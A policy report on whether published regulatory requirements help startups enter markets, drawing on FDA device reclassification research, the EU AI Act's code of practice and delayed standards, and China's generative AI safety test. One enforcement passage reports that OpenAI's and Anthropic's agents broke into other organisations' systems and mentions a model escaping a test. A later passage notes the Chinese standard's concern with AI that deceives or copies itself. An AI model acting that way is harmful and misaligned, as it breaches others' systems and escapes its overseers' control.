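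### Publication or lighter proof?

Rogers's estimates, including the 600%, combine the effects of several changes, so the 600% can't be attributed to the published requirements alone. When a type of device moved from Class III to Class II, companies no longer had to run their own clinical trials to show that their devices were safe and effective. They could point to a similar product instead. They also had a published list of requirements to follow, known as special controls, which Class III devices don't have.

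The lighter burden of proof was probably the main reason new firms entered. Moving a device from Class III to Class II saves a company around $51 million, by Makower and colleagues' figures, and no guidance document could save that much if the company still had to run the trials. New firms also entered after the moves to Class I, which generally removed requirements without adding a new protocol.

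The FDA may still have needed the published controls to make the moves. It moved one device that blocks blood vessels only after decades of use had produced enough evidence to set performance standards. Without such standards, it would have had little basis for accepting similarity to an existing device in place of a trial.

Neither Stern's nor Rogers's study shows how many small firms enter when a regulator publishes its requirements and keeps them just as strict. Stern's result comes closer to the effect of publication alone, because later applicants still needed full approval, but she measured time rather than entry. Rogers measured entry, but after a change that also made the evidence much cheaper.

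### Whether patients were safer

Rogers states in his abstract that severe adverse events don't increase, but in his preferred comparison for devices moved from Class III to Class II, reported hospitalisations rose by about three a year for each type of device, from an average of one every four years. Deaths rose by almost one a year, though that estimate is only marginally significant. The other two comparisons give similar figures for hospitalisations but are too imprecise to rule out chance.

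More people were probably using the devices, so the risk to each patient may not have changed. The 2023 version adjusted for use in six device types, and the increase disappeared. In the newer version, Rogers could link only three of the 12 types to suitable insurance claims, which he considers too few for that adjustment.

After devices moved from Class II to Class I, reported hospitalisations were 61% to 71% lower than Rogers estimates they would have been without the move. The estimated reduction of 1.77 a year is larger than the average of 0.14 a year these devices had before the move, so the result depends heavily on how much reports rose for the comparison devices.

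Rogers attributes the improvement to lawsuits. In the 1990s, FDA clearance gave many Class II manufacturers substantial protection against injury claims, and they lost it when their devices moved to Class I. Larger companies improved safety most, which fits this explanation because a small company can go bankrupt instead of paying damages. Devices that moved in 2015 had no such protection to lose, and their safety didn't change.

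The effect also varied with how long a type of device had been on the market. Rogers estimates that moving a type to Class II makes its devices more dangerous if the type is less than about 30 years old, and that moving it to Class I does so if the type is less than about 63. These ages come from straight lines fitted to varied devices, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. The general pattern makes sense, because doctors and engineers need time to discover how a product fails.

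Lighter rules can also leave buyers with less information. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2015) compared American device rules with Europe's looser ones. Testing delayed entry and made it more expensive, but it also gave doctors and patients valuable information about quality. In the paper's economic model, American policy was indistinguishable from the best available policy, while Europe would have benefited from more testing. These results are a good reason to doubt Makower and colleagues' conclusion that Europe's faster approvals showed the FDA was too slow.

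### Know-how that stays inside firms

Rogers found that much of the relevant knowledge stays with companies that have already been through the approval process, even though published rules should in theory let every company learn the same things. He measured a firm's regulatory experience by adding up the days it had previously spent waiting for FDA approvals, and then divided firms into four groups.

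After devices moved from Class III to Class II, the least experienced group of firms submitted about 850% more new devices and the most experienced group about 50% more. Inexperienced firms started from a lower base, which inflates their percentage. Still, the old rules should not have held them back so much more than other firms if they could have bought the same knowledge from a consultant.

Rogers describes the advantage with a learning curve. A firm's approval delay is

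β × T^(−γ)

where T is its past experience, β is the delay for a firm with no experience (T = 1), and γ measures how quickly firms learn. If γ were 0.5, for example, a firm with four times the experience would wait half as long. If γ were zero, experience would make no difference.

He suggests two reasons for the curve. New companies report that hiring regulatory experts helps little and that they have to learn the process themselves. The FDA may also trust companies it knows and review their products faster. Published guidance could help companies learn the process, but it wouldn't do much to earn the FDA's trust. Money doesn't seem to explain the pattern, since larger firms in his data didn't have more FDA experience than smaller ones. His measure is flawed in that it counts a company as very experienced if its applications repeatedly got stuck.

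In the 2023 version, Rogers simulated what would happen if simpler procedures reduced the advantage of experience. Submissions of new devices rose by up to 63% in the simulation, with the largest gains among the least experienced firms. This is probably the closest thing to an estimate of how much clearer requirements could help newcomers. But Rogers assumed that the advantage would shrink, so the simulation doesn't show that publishing a document would shrink it.

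*Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745 on Software* finds that a lack of knowledge can keep companies, especially startups, out of the European medical software market too, and that acquiring the necessary skills adds to their costs.

### What this means for AI developers

Frontier AI resembles a new category of device in that developers and regulators have not settled which tests a model should pass or how to interpret the results. Under an approval system, settling these questions could take months. Stern's findings suggest that guidance could reduce that delay even while the technology is still new.

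Guidance would therefore matter much more under a licensing law than under the state laws. If guidance cut the delay in the entry example by 40%, as in Stern's study, it would save $12 million. The example assumed $15 million, which was slightly optimistic but reasonable.

An approval system for AI might also delay different companies than device approval does, because the delay falls on whoever goes first. Small device makers tend to avoid going first, while at the AI frontier large developers usually get there first anyway. The large developers would bear the cost of working out what the regulator requires, and startups could follow at lower cost if the regulator published what it had learned. A startup with an unusual kind of model would not get this help, because it would be the first to seek approval for that kind of model.

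The Class II route, which relies on similarity to an approved device, would be harder to copy for AI. A contact lens made from much the same material as an approved one will probably behave like it, but a model trained in much the same way as its predecessor with ten times the compute may have dangerous abilities that the predecessor lacked. The approach might work for models well behind the frontier. If a new model is no better at dangerous tasks than one that has been public for a year, and its safeguards are as good, a regulator could reasonably accept a shorter set of tests, which would mostly help smaller developers.

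Device regulators can also wait longer for evidence than AI regulators can. No frontier model would qualify for lighter treatment under Rogers's 30-year standard. A popular model may get more use in a month than an implant gets in decades, so its common faults should show up quickly. But safe everyday use is little evidence of whether someone could use the model to build a biological weapon.

Lawsuits would also be a weaker safeguard, because a startup could never pay for the damage from a catastrophe. Rogers proposes that small device firms carry liability insurance, which would give insurers a reason to check the firms' safety. For an AI startup, paying the premium would be another barrier to entry, and insurers might find the risk very hard to price.

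The device research applies most directly to startups that sell medical AI, because the FDA already regulates many of their products as devices. Stern's *The Regulation of Medical AI* (2022) covers this regulation. The FDA's *Devices Guidances* page lists early 2026 documents on clinical decision support software and cybersecurity. A startup can read these for free but must still pay for any clinical trials it needs. The survey's $24 million average for Class II is eight times a $3 million seed round. A simple product similar to one already on sale should cost far less, so for a medical AI startup, having a similar product on the market could matter more than any guidance document.

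## The EU AI Act: one set of duties with a published code, another without standards

The FDA usually publishes guidance for a type of medical device years after it starts to regulate it. The EU's AI Act allows a comparison within one law, because officials had instructions ready in time for one set of duties but not another. Developers of general-purpose models got a code of practice in July 2025, about three weeks before their duties began. Companies that sell high-risk applications, such as software that ranks job applicants, were due to get technical standards by April 2025. By October 2026 they had only one standard, and the EU had postponed their duties by at least a year.

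### Two thresholds for general-purpose models

The European Commission's guidelines generally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, that much training costs about $100,000, so the lighter duties apply even to quite small developers. These developers have to document the model, give information to firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, for which the Commission provides a template.

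The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, which costs roughly $10 million. Its developer must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights, unless it convinces the Commission that the model is an exception. The Act has no revenue test like California's, so Alder, the invented company with $40 million in revenue, would have all of these duties.

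Under the guidelines, an application firm that modifies another company's model becomes the developer of a general-purpose model only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original's training compute, which is far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

The timetable gives incumbents a small advantage. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, while later models must comply from release. A newcomer has no older model to sell in the meantime. The advantage is shrinking quickly, though, because few customers still want a model from early 2025.

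### What the Code offers a small developer

The Code of Practice has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only developers above the upper threshold need the third.

The transparency chapter includes a template, the Model Documentation Form. Developers fill in the model's licence, version, release date, architecture, size and intended uses. They also describe how they trained the model, where they got the data and how they selected it, and how much computing power and energy they used. They must complete the form before release, keep it for ten years and send it to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, on request. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

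A company that kept decent records could probably complete the form in a matter of days, though nobody seems to have timed it. The form mainly saves a small developer from guessing how much detail the law requires.

The Code also helps firms that build applications on other companies' models. A model developer that signs it must answer these firms' requests for documentation within 14 days, unless it has a good reason for delay. A startup building a hiring tool, for example, needs this documentation for its own compliance and would otherwise have little power to demand it.

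The safety chapter is much more demanding. A developer must write a framework setting out when it will test the model, how it sorts risks into tiers and who is responsible for them. It must finish the framework within four weeks of telling the Commission that a model meets the threshold, and at least two weeks before the model goes on sale. It then has five business days to send the AI Office an unredacted copy, and must also send a separate report on each model before release. The developer must also give enough outside evaluators free access to its most advanced versions, including some with few safeguards.

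The Code adds a fixed cost and some months of internal work before a company can enter the market, but the company doesn't have to wait for a regulator's permission. The Commission can still restrict or withdraw a model later.

Smaller companies can ask the AI Office for help with monitoring their models after release. Under the EU's usual definition, a company is small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 employees and no more than €50 million in revenue. Even Safe Superintelligence, with about 50 staff, would probably qualify. This help would be of some use to a short-staffed laboratory, but the laboratory would still have to do the testing itself.

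The Code also has a limited version of the FDA's Class II route. Some duties are lighter if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than another one. For example, its developer need not publish summaries of its framework and model report. This helps established developers more, because they can compare a new model with their own previous one, while a newcomer would need detailed information about somebody else's model.

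Officials have continued to publish guidance on the Code. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains one commitment, which covers who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. Developers have to assign four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The report interprets the wording, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with priorities and a checklist. A small laboratory could use the checklist instead of paying a law firm for a memo. But the report came out on 28 October 2026, 15 months after the Code and almost three months after enforcement began, too late to help anyone meet the first deadline.

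### What a signature is worth

Signing the Code does not create a presumption of conformity. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the Commission presents the Code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but only harmonised standards create that presumption. The Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. The Code's copyright chapter is explicit that a developer that follows it can still lose in court under copyright law.

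A company that signs the Code chooses it as the method for showing that it complies. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer that does not sign has to demonstrate compliance by other means. A large company can afford to develop and defend its own method. For a small one, the Code is close to the compromise described earlier, a detailed protocol that is sufficient in practice but not compulsory.

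When the Commission confirmed the Code as an official compliance tool, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories would also probably face less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Commission has acknowledged that signatories may need time to put some measures in place, such as those for cybersecurity.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it can be a larger share of revenue for a small company. For Alder, €15 million would be about 40% of a year's revenue.

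### Who has signed

The European Commission listed 21 full signatories in September 2026. Seven are large companies by any measure: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and ServiceNow. Fastweb is an Italian telecoms operator. The other 13 are much smaller than the technology giants, though some are well funded:

- AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs and Bria AI
- Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, LINAGORA and Mistral AI
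- Open Hippo, Pleias and WRITER

xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign at all. DeepSeek and MiniMax are missing from the list, as are Safe Superintelligence, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines, although a company with no model on the European market has nothing to sign for.

The European Commission's list of signatories shrank from 28 in April 2026 to 21 by September. Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing were no longer on it, and only AI Studio Delta had joined. Some of the eight may never have trained a general-purpose model, in which case the Code didn't apply to them. This explanation seems at least as likely as small firms giving up on the Code.

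Many small developers signed the Code, which is weak evidence that they didn't find it prohibitive. Most of them probably train models using less than 10^25 FLOP, so they accepted the documentation form and the copyright policy but little or nothing from the safety chapter. Any developer that found the Code too expensive also wouldn't be on the list of signatories. No one seems to have published a figure for what signing cost or saved.

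### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines. The week before, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff.

Three weeks later, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The requests showed that the Office now expected developers to have their documents ready, and to have either signed the Code or complied with its three chapters in another way. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions, which implies that the Office also wrote to some developers whose models fall below the upper threshold. Mätzler's firm represents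 developers before the regulator, so he sees these requests first-hand, but he also benefits if readers find them daunting.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed to Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but she didn't name the companies (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, puts the number of recipients at more than 30 and says the copyright questions went especially to developers that had stayed out of voluntary talks or published no summary of their training data. If the number is right, at least nine recipients hadn't signed any part of the Code. That would fit the expectation that cooperative companies attract less scrutiny, but the blog is too weak a source to settle it.

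Two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, have faced the toughest scrutiny. Their agents broke into other organisations' systems during the summer, and on 11 September a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By mid-October the EU was investigating both companies, according to Euronews (2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). It is unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test, and lawyers dispute how far the law reaches (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In early December, CNA's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026), citing Bloomberg, said that the companies were expected to face investigations, which suggests that the earlier inquiries had been informal.

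The Commission doesn't appear to have fined anyone yet. With 36 evaluators and two very large companies to deal with, it is unlikely to spend much time on a startup that made mistakes on its form. But four months is a short record, and a small company can't count on being ignored.

### How standards are supposed to work for high-risk products

*The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* traces the design of the high-risk rules to European product safety law. Under that approach, in use since 1985, legislators set general goals and engineers turn them into detailed specifications. For instance, the AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and a standard would specify how a company should measure and document it.

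These specifications are called harmonised standards, and each one goes through four steps:

1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, in this case CEN and CENELEC, for a standard.
2. Their committees draft it and agree on a text.
3. The Commission checks the text against the law.
4. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

Only the last step creates the presumption of conformity. Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, notes in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that the reference often appears months or even years after the standard. Until then, a company can follow the standard, and may well build a better product by doing so, but a regulator doesn't have to accept that as proof of compliance.

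For a startup, the presumption is worth more than the Code's weaker status because, in a dispute, the regulator must show why the standard wasn't enough. Without a standard, the startup must explain why its own method is good enough, which Smith's *What happened* describes as more complex and costly.

### Why the standards came late

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final, so the committees had to start work on requirements that legislators were still negotiating. After the Act was published in July 2024, the Commission had to revise its request to match, and it finished only in June 2025. By then the standards bodies had missed the original deadline of April 2025, and they also missed the new deadline of August 2025.

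The first usable standard, EN 18286:2026 on quality management systems, arrived in October 2026. The Commission announced on 19 October that the Official Journal had published the reference to it, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The European Parliamentary Research Service reported that month that the other standards were still in development.

The quality management standard was a good one for small firms to get first, because a quality management system accounts for most of the often-quoted €400,000 cost for a company bringing its first high-risk product to market. But the presumption of conformity applies only to the duties that a standard covers. A company with perfect internal procedures still has no official method for showing that its product is accurate, secure or properly supervised by people.

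National standards bodies normally sell harmonised standards. The EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that the public interest requires access to them because they are part of EU law, but a startup may still find it quicker to buy them. The price is small compared with €400,000, so it is a minor barrier at most.

Outsiders also have trouble seeing how the committees work. In November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the EU's ombudswoman, asked the Commission for more openness about the process (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). A large company can pay an engineer to sit on a committee for three years, but few startups can. If outsiders can't tell who proposed what, they can't easily know whether a standard mainly describes good practice or the practices of the companies on the committee.

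### How the duties moved

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the proposal would delay them until after the Commission had confirmed that standards or other official tools were available. The duties would start six months after that confirmation for listed uses such as hiring, and 12 months after it for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Without confirmation, they would start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the regulated products.

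The amendments became law in 2026 with those two starting dates. Companies with listed uses got 16 more months to comply, and those with regulated products got another year. The duties for general-purpose models did not change.

National governments were also behind schedule. The deadline for telling the Commission whom companies should contact about market surveillance was August 2025, but only eight of the 27 member states had done so by March 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026). So in most of the EU, a startup with a question about its product had no standard to read and no confirmed official to ask.

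By August 2027, each country should also have a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test products under a regulator's supervision. The first high-risk duties begin four months later, which leaves a small company little time to apply, run a test and act on the results.

### What the Commission expected to save

The European Commission expected the proposal to save up to €429.5 million a year, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament. The Commission set out the expected savings in its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025).

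| Change | Calculation | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|
| Companies no longer have to ensure that staff understand AI | 222,750 firms × €1,000 | €222.75 million |
| High-risk duties start later | 34% × (€100–500 million for compliance + €100 million for checks) | €68–204 million |
| Mid-sized firms get the lighter paperwork that small ones have | 1,250 firms × 25% of €8,000 | €2.5 million |
| Firms no longer register systems that are exempt from the high-risk rules | 1,485 firms × 2.5 hours × €40 | €0.15 million |

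The Commission expected national authorities to save another €3.7 million, because the AI Office would take over some of their supervision.

More than half of the total comes from the duty to ensure that staff understand AI, which has little to do with entry into the AI market because it applied to every company that used AI, including shops and law firms. The €1,000 figure is also a guess. In a Commission survey, 36% of respondents put their extra yearly cost at up to €10,000, and 17% at €10,000 to €50,000. The Commission chose a much lower figure because large companies were over-represented in the survey and many firms would have trained their staff anyway.

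The second row matters most here because it gives an official estimate of what missing standards cost. The 34% comes from the same survey, which covered companies that had volunteered to follow the Act early. Asked how much more compliance would cost without harmonised standards, 20% expected an increase of more than 80%, about 13% expected 50–80%, and about 27% expected 20–50%. The other 40% gave no figure.

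The Commission doesn't show how it got from these answers to 34%, but the arithmetic works if the first group counts as 80%, the next two count at their midpoints, and everyone who gave no figure counts as zero:

0.2 × 80 + 0.133 × 65 + 0.267 × 35 + 0.4 × 0 ≈ 34

The estimate is too low because it counts companies that did not answer as zero. The average among those that did answer is about 57%, and using that figure would raise the yearly saving to between €113 million and €340 million.

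The survey had only 44 responses in total, and the percentages for this question fit either 15 or 30 answers. The 34% therefore rests on the opinions of nine or 18 companies, which were guessing about a future cost and knew that the Commission was considering a delay. The exact number deserves little weight, but as a rough guide, 34% of €400,000 is €136,000, or about 5% of a $3 million seed round. Missing standards would then add a substantial cost, though not enough to stop most startups.

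The €2.5 million saving for mid-sized firms seems to be miscalculated. The Commission starts with 38,000 such firms and assumes that 41% use AI, that a third of those also develop it, and that the Act's requirements affect 10% of the developers. That gives about 520 firms and a saving of roughly €1 million. The Commission's figure of 1,250 firms is close to the result without the 41% step. These firms are too big for the EU's small-business rules, so the saving doesn't apply to startups.

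The table has no figure for the change most relevant to startups. The proposal let all small and medium-sized companies use the simplified quality management system that the Act had reserved for firms with fewer than ten employees. The Commission estimated that this would affect about 7,000 companies. If each saved €10,000, the total would be €70 million, or 28 times the saving for mid-sized firms.

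The later start will spare companies the extra cost permanently only if the standards are ready by December 2027. Otherwise, it will just postpone that cost. In the meantime, companies save the whole cost of compliance, not just the 34%, and the public goes without the protection that compliance is meant to provide.

### What small firms asked for

The Commission's consultations strongly suggest that businesses wanted to be told how to comply. Among companies that develop AI, 62 named the lack of standards, guidance or other tools as the main obstacle to implementing the Act, and 52 named uncertainty about which rules applied to them. In the survey of early adopters, 75% cited ambiguous requirements and a lack of guidance, and 52.5% cited delays to the standards. Niestadt reports that small and medium-sized companies asked for support tools, guidance and simpler compliance rather than changes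 to the law.

In a separate panel of small and medium-sized companies, 30% reported uncertainty about the law's scope and the rules that applied to them, making it the most common difficulty. Access to standards, guidance and similar tools came second, at 18%. A founder has to know whether a product is high-risk before worrying about how to test it, so a clear list of examples might help more new firms than a technical standard, and it would be much quicker to write. In November 2025 the Commission's to-do list still included guidelines on which products are high-risk, along with at least nine other sets of guidelines.

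Lobby groups disagreed about when the duties should start. SMEunited, which represents small businesses, wanted the start to depend on the standards and official guidance being available. CCIA Europe, an association of technology companies that includes some of the largest, preferred fixed dates, which legislators chose. The disagreement bears on entry because larger companies can perhaps do without a standard as long as they know when the duties begin, while small ones need the standard itself. That explanation is only an inference from two position papers, and CCIA's members may simply have wanted to plan ahead.

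Not every small-business group thought paperwork was the main problem. The European Digital SME Alliance called the Omnibus a step forward but said simplification alone wouldn't reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology. It wanted governments to favour European suppliers when they buy.

### The case against the delay

The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were "technical in nature". Its own rules call for one when a proposal is likely to have a major impact or when there are several policy options. A change that moves the Act's main duties by 16 months and that the Commission values at up to €204 million a year is hard to describe as technical. An assessment might also have caught the error in the count of mid-sized firms.

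BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argued that the proposals went far beyond targeted changes, and it objected to both the delay and the lighter rules for mid-sized firms. Civil society groups and the EU's data protection authorities wanted companies to keep registering products that the companies had themselves judged not to be high-risk. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU's institutions, supported linking the deadlines to the standards but didn't want decisions about whether products are high-risk to stay entirely within companies.

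Critics of dropping registration seem to have the better argument. The Commission itself estimated that registering would cost each company about €100, so dropping the requirement does almost nothing for a startup. It also removes a public record that could have shown others how companies interpret the rules.

Some campaigners, and even some standards bodies, warned that a delay would discourage companies from investing in compliance. It could also hurt small firms that prepared early. A startup that spent €100,000 in 2025 to be ready for August 2026 lost its head start and now competes with rivals that waited. If companies come to expect another postponement, those that prepare early will keep losing out. The Commission accepted that the delay would postpone some protection of fundamental rights, but considered this proportionate because the alternative was to enforce rules that companies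 couldn't follow, or could follow only at great expense.

### What the contrast shows

The EU was willing to apply the general-purpose duties once there was a code, and it postponed the high-risk duties largely because there were no standards. Governments don't usually delay a flagship law because standards are missing, so this suggests that officials saw the lack of a protocol as a burden separate from the duties themselves. Their motives were mixed, though, because the missing standards were also a convenient reason to grant a delay that many businesses wanted for its own sake. European telecoms groups asked for a full year after the standards were ready.

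The two sets of duties also differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough. A few dozen developers make general-purpose models, and the AI Office can talk to each of them. The high-risk rules cover thousands of companies in fields as different as hiring and medicine, so their standards were bound to be harder to write.

The standards also took longer because they carry more legal weight. The Code needed no agreement from national standards bodies and no reference in the Official Journal, and it was finished before the duties began, but companies that follow it get no presumption of conformity. For a startup with 18 months of funding, a reasonably good document now is probably more useful than a legally stronger one in three years. The Commission could have published an interim code for high-risk products and replaced it with standards later, and its proposal allowed for tools other than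 standards.

None of this evidence measures entry. Nobody has counted how many companies gave up on a high-risk product because there was no standard, or how many general-purpose developers started because there was a code. The standards will probably appear in the Official Journal one at a time, so researchers could compare entry before and after each one. For example, they could compare the number of new firms in hiring software with the number in similar software that the Act doesn't treat as high-risk. They would have to start collecting the figures soon, because the duties begin in December 2027 whether or not the other standards are ready.

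## China's published safety test for generative AI services

Chinese regulators issued rules for generative AI in July 2023 and had a detailed test for them by February 2024, moving much faster than Europe's standards bodies. The rules, known as the Interim Measures, cover chatbots, image generators and similar services offered to the public. They have no size threshold, so a five-person application firm must meet the same requirements as Alibaba. The test is a poor model for frontier safety because much of it concerns political content and very little concerns the dangers that frontier laws address, but it is evidence about how a published test works for small firms.

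### Filing and registration

A company must file its service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before launch if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice that means nearly every generative AI product for the public. The Guangzhou municipal government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, describes the process:

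1. The company gets the forms from the provincial office of the regulator.
2. It tests its own model, writes up the results and sets up test accounts for officials.
3. The provincial office checks the documents and tests the model. If the model falls short, the company changes it and tries again.
4. The CAC repeats the review. It then either issues a filing number or makes the company start over.

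The company submits its safety assessment, list of blocked keywords and test questions, among other documents. It also provides accounts with and without its extra content filter, so officials can see what the model produces on its own.

Application firms can use a lighter process called registration. A firm that directly calls a model somebody else has filed, for example through an API, registers with the local office and doesn't need a safety assessment report. *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, by AppInChina, a company that helps foreign firms enter the Chinese market, says a firm needs the full filing if it fine-tunes a model or runs its own copy. Qian's *China's AI Landscape* also treats fine-tuning as a heavier case, but it counts an unmodified open model that a firm installs itself among the lighter ones. This differs greatly from the American state laws and the European guidelines, under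 which ordinary fine-tuning doesn't turn a startup into a model developer.

### What the test requires

TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published the first final version of the test in 2024 as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China then published a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), which took effect in November 2025.

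Both versions list the same 31 risks. Eight come under "socialist core values" and range from subversion to pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of people's rights, such as defamation. The last two are inaccurate answers and useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Result it needs |
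|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | A random sample | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% free of the listed risks |
| Training data, by software | 10% of all the data | 98% free of the listed risks |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
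| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | Refuses at most 5% |

The company checks the model's answers by hand and with software. It keeps a library of 10,000 keywords, which it updates every week, and it refreshes the question banks every month.

In the 2024 document, the sizes of the keyword library and the main question bank are only recommendations, marked by the word "should", and can't affect the overall result. Of the numbers in the table, the 2025 standard keeps only the 5% limit and the 90% pass rate as requirements. The rest are in an appendix "for reference".

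A company can run the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. If it runs its own, the report must be signed by the head of the company, the head of the safety assessment and the head of the legal review, though the head of the company may sign in two of those roles. The people who label training data can't review the labels, so even a tiny firm needs at least two people for that work. The only requirement that depends on the service's scale is the number of staff who monitor it.

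The 2024 document allows a company to use a different method if it can prove the method is just as safe. This is close to the compromise described earlier, a detailed protocol that is sufficient but not compulsory. But the company still has to mark that item "does not conform", so its overall result can only be partial compliance, and officials decide what happens next.

The 2024 document also told companies that build on someone else's model to use one its developer had already filed. That would have steered startups towards established suppliers. The 2025 standard doesn't repeat the rule, but a firm still needs a filed model to use the lighter route.

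The startups DeepSeek, MiniMax and 01.AI helped write the 2025 standard, alongside Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei. So did RealAI and NetEase, which sell safety testing to other AI companies. These two stand to gain from a test that small firms find hard to pass alone, though there is no evidence that they made it harder.

### Mostly about content

The refusal questions cover only the "core values" and discrimination risks. A model must refuse questions that invite subversion, for example, but it must answer ordinary questions about China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs". According to *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, the regulator wants to prevent models from, for example, calling Taiwan an independent country or explaining what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989.

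TC260-003 has one passage on frontier dangers. Under it, companies should pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy or modify itself, write malware, or help someone make biological or chemical weapons. The passage includes no test questions or pass rate for these dangers, and the 2025 standard omits it. According to ChinaTalk, regulators have reacted little to leading Chinese companies' weak results on tests for such dangers.

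A 90% pass rate would be useless against those dangers anyway. A chatbot that gives an offensive answer one time in ten embarrasses its developer, but if it gives a working recipe for a pathogen that often, anyone can get one by asking repeatedly.

### What filing costs

A ChinaTalk writer posed as a student startup that had fine-tuned an Alibaba model and asked consultants on the shopping site Taobao for help with the filing. The consultants quoted between ¥15,000 and ¥80,000, or about $2,000 to $11,000. The highest quote is less than 0.4% of a $3 million seed round. The price covers the paperwork, but the startup still has to improve the model on its own.

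ChinaTalk and Qian both report that the review takes two to five months. Qian puts it at two to three months for a service that only deploys an existing model. A rejection can stretch the whole process to about a year. If a five-person startup spends $20,000 a month, a four-month review costs it $80,000, about seven times the highest quote. Delay is therefore the largest cost, as in the entry example, even though this firm is thousands of times smaller than a frontier developer.

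An established company may be able to skip much of the months-long wait that a newcomer faces and release a new model after an internal check. TC260 asks developers to reassess a model in-house after an important update, and Qian finds that the register mostly does not show new versions. For instance, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry.

Some startups receive more money for filing than they spend on it. Qian reports that dozens of cities pay a one-time reward of ¥500,000 to ¥5 million per filing. The smallest reward is six times the highest quote from a consultant. But many schemes have conditions, such as a minimum model size or local incorporation, and some are competitive, so a founder can't count on the money.

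### Did a precise test make entry easier?

The April 2023 draft of the Interim Measures required training data and outputs to be "true and accurate", which the Carnegie Endowment (2023) called a potentially insurmountable hurdle for chatbots. The final version was more lenient, but Bit Wise, a pseudonymous ChinaTalk contributor, still describes it as "relatively abstract" in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*.

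The published test almost certainly made it easier to prepare a filing, because a startup can check 4,000 items of training data by hand and count the bad ones, but it can't prove that everything a chatbot says will be true. One consultant offered to write all the documents in 15 working days and refund the fee if the regulator rejected them, which would have been reckless if nobody knew what the documents should contain.

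It is much less clear that the test made approval predictable. Researchers disagree about whether the process works as registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, cites lawyers who say that many firms now merely register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argues that officials have run it more like a licensing regime, withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise interviewed several Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024 who had guided companies through the process, and their accounts mostly support Sheehan. The lawyers said that officials test the model before launch, sometimes through several rounds of fine-tuning, and can keep it offline until they are satisfied.

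Both scholars could be right, since they may be describing different filings. The lawyers described China's algorithm register, which dates from 2022, as largely a formality. China also has a newer, harder review for generative AI.

Officials keep a lot of discretion in that review:

- They decide whether a service counts as public. Industry insiders told Bit Wise that this sometimes includes products meant only for businesses.
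- They test with their own questions, which they don't publish.
- They interpret risks as broad as harm to "the image of the state".
- They decide when to stop asking for changes.

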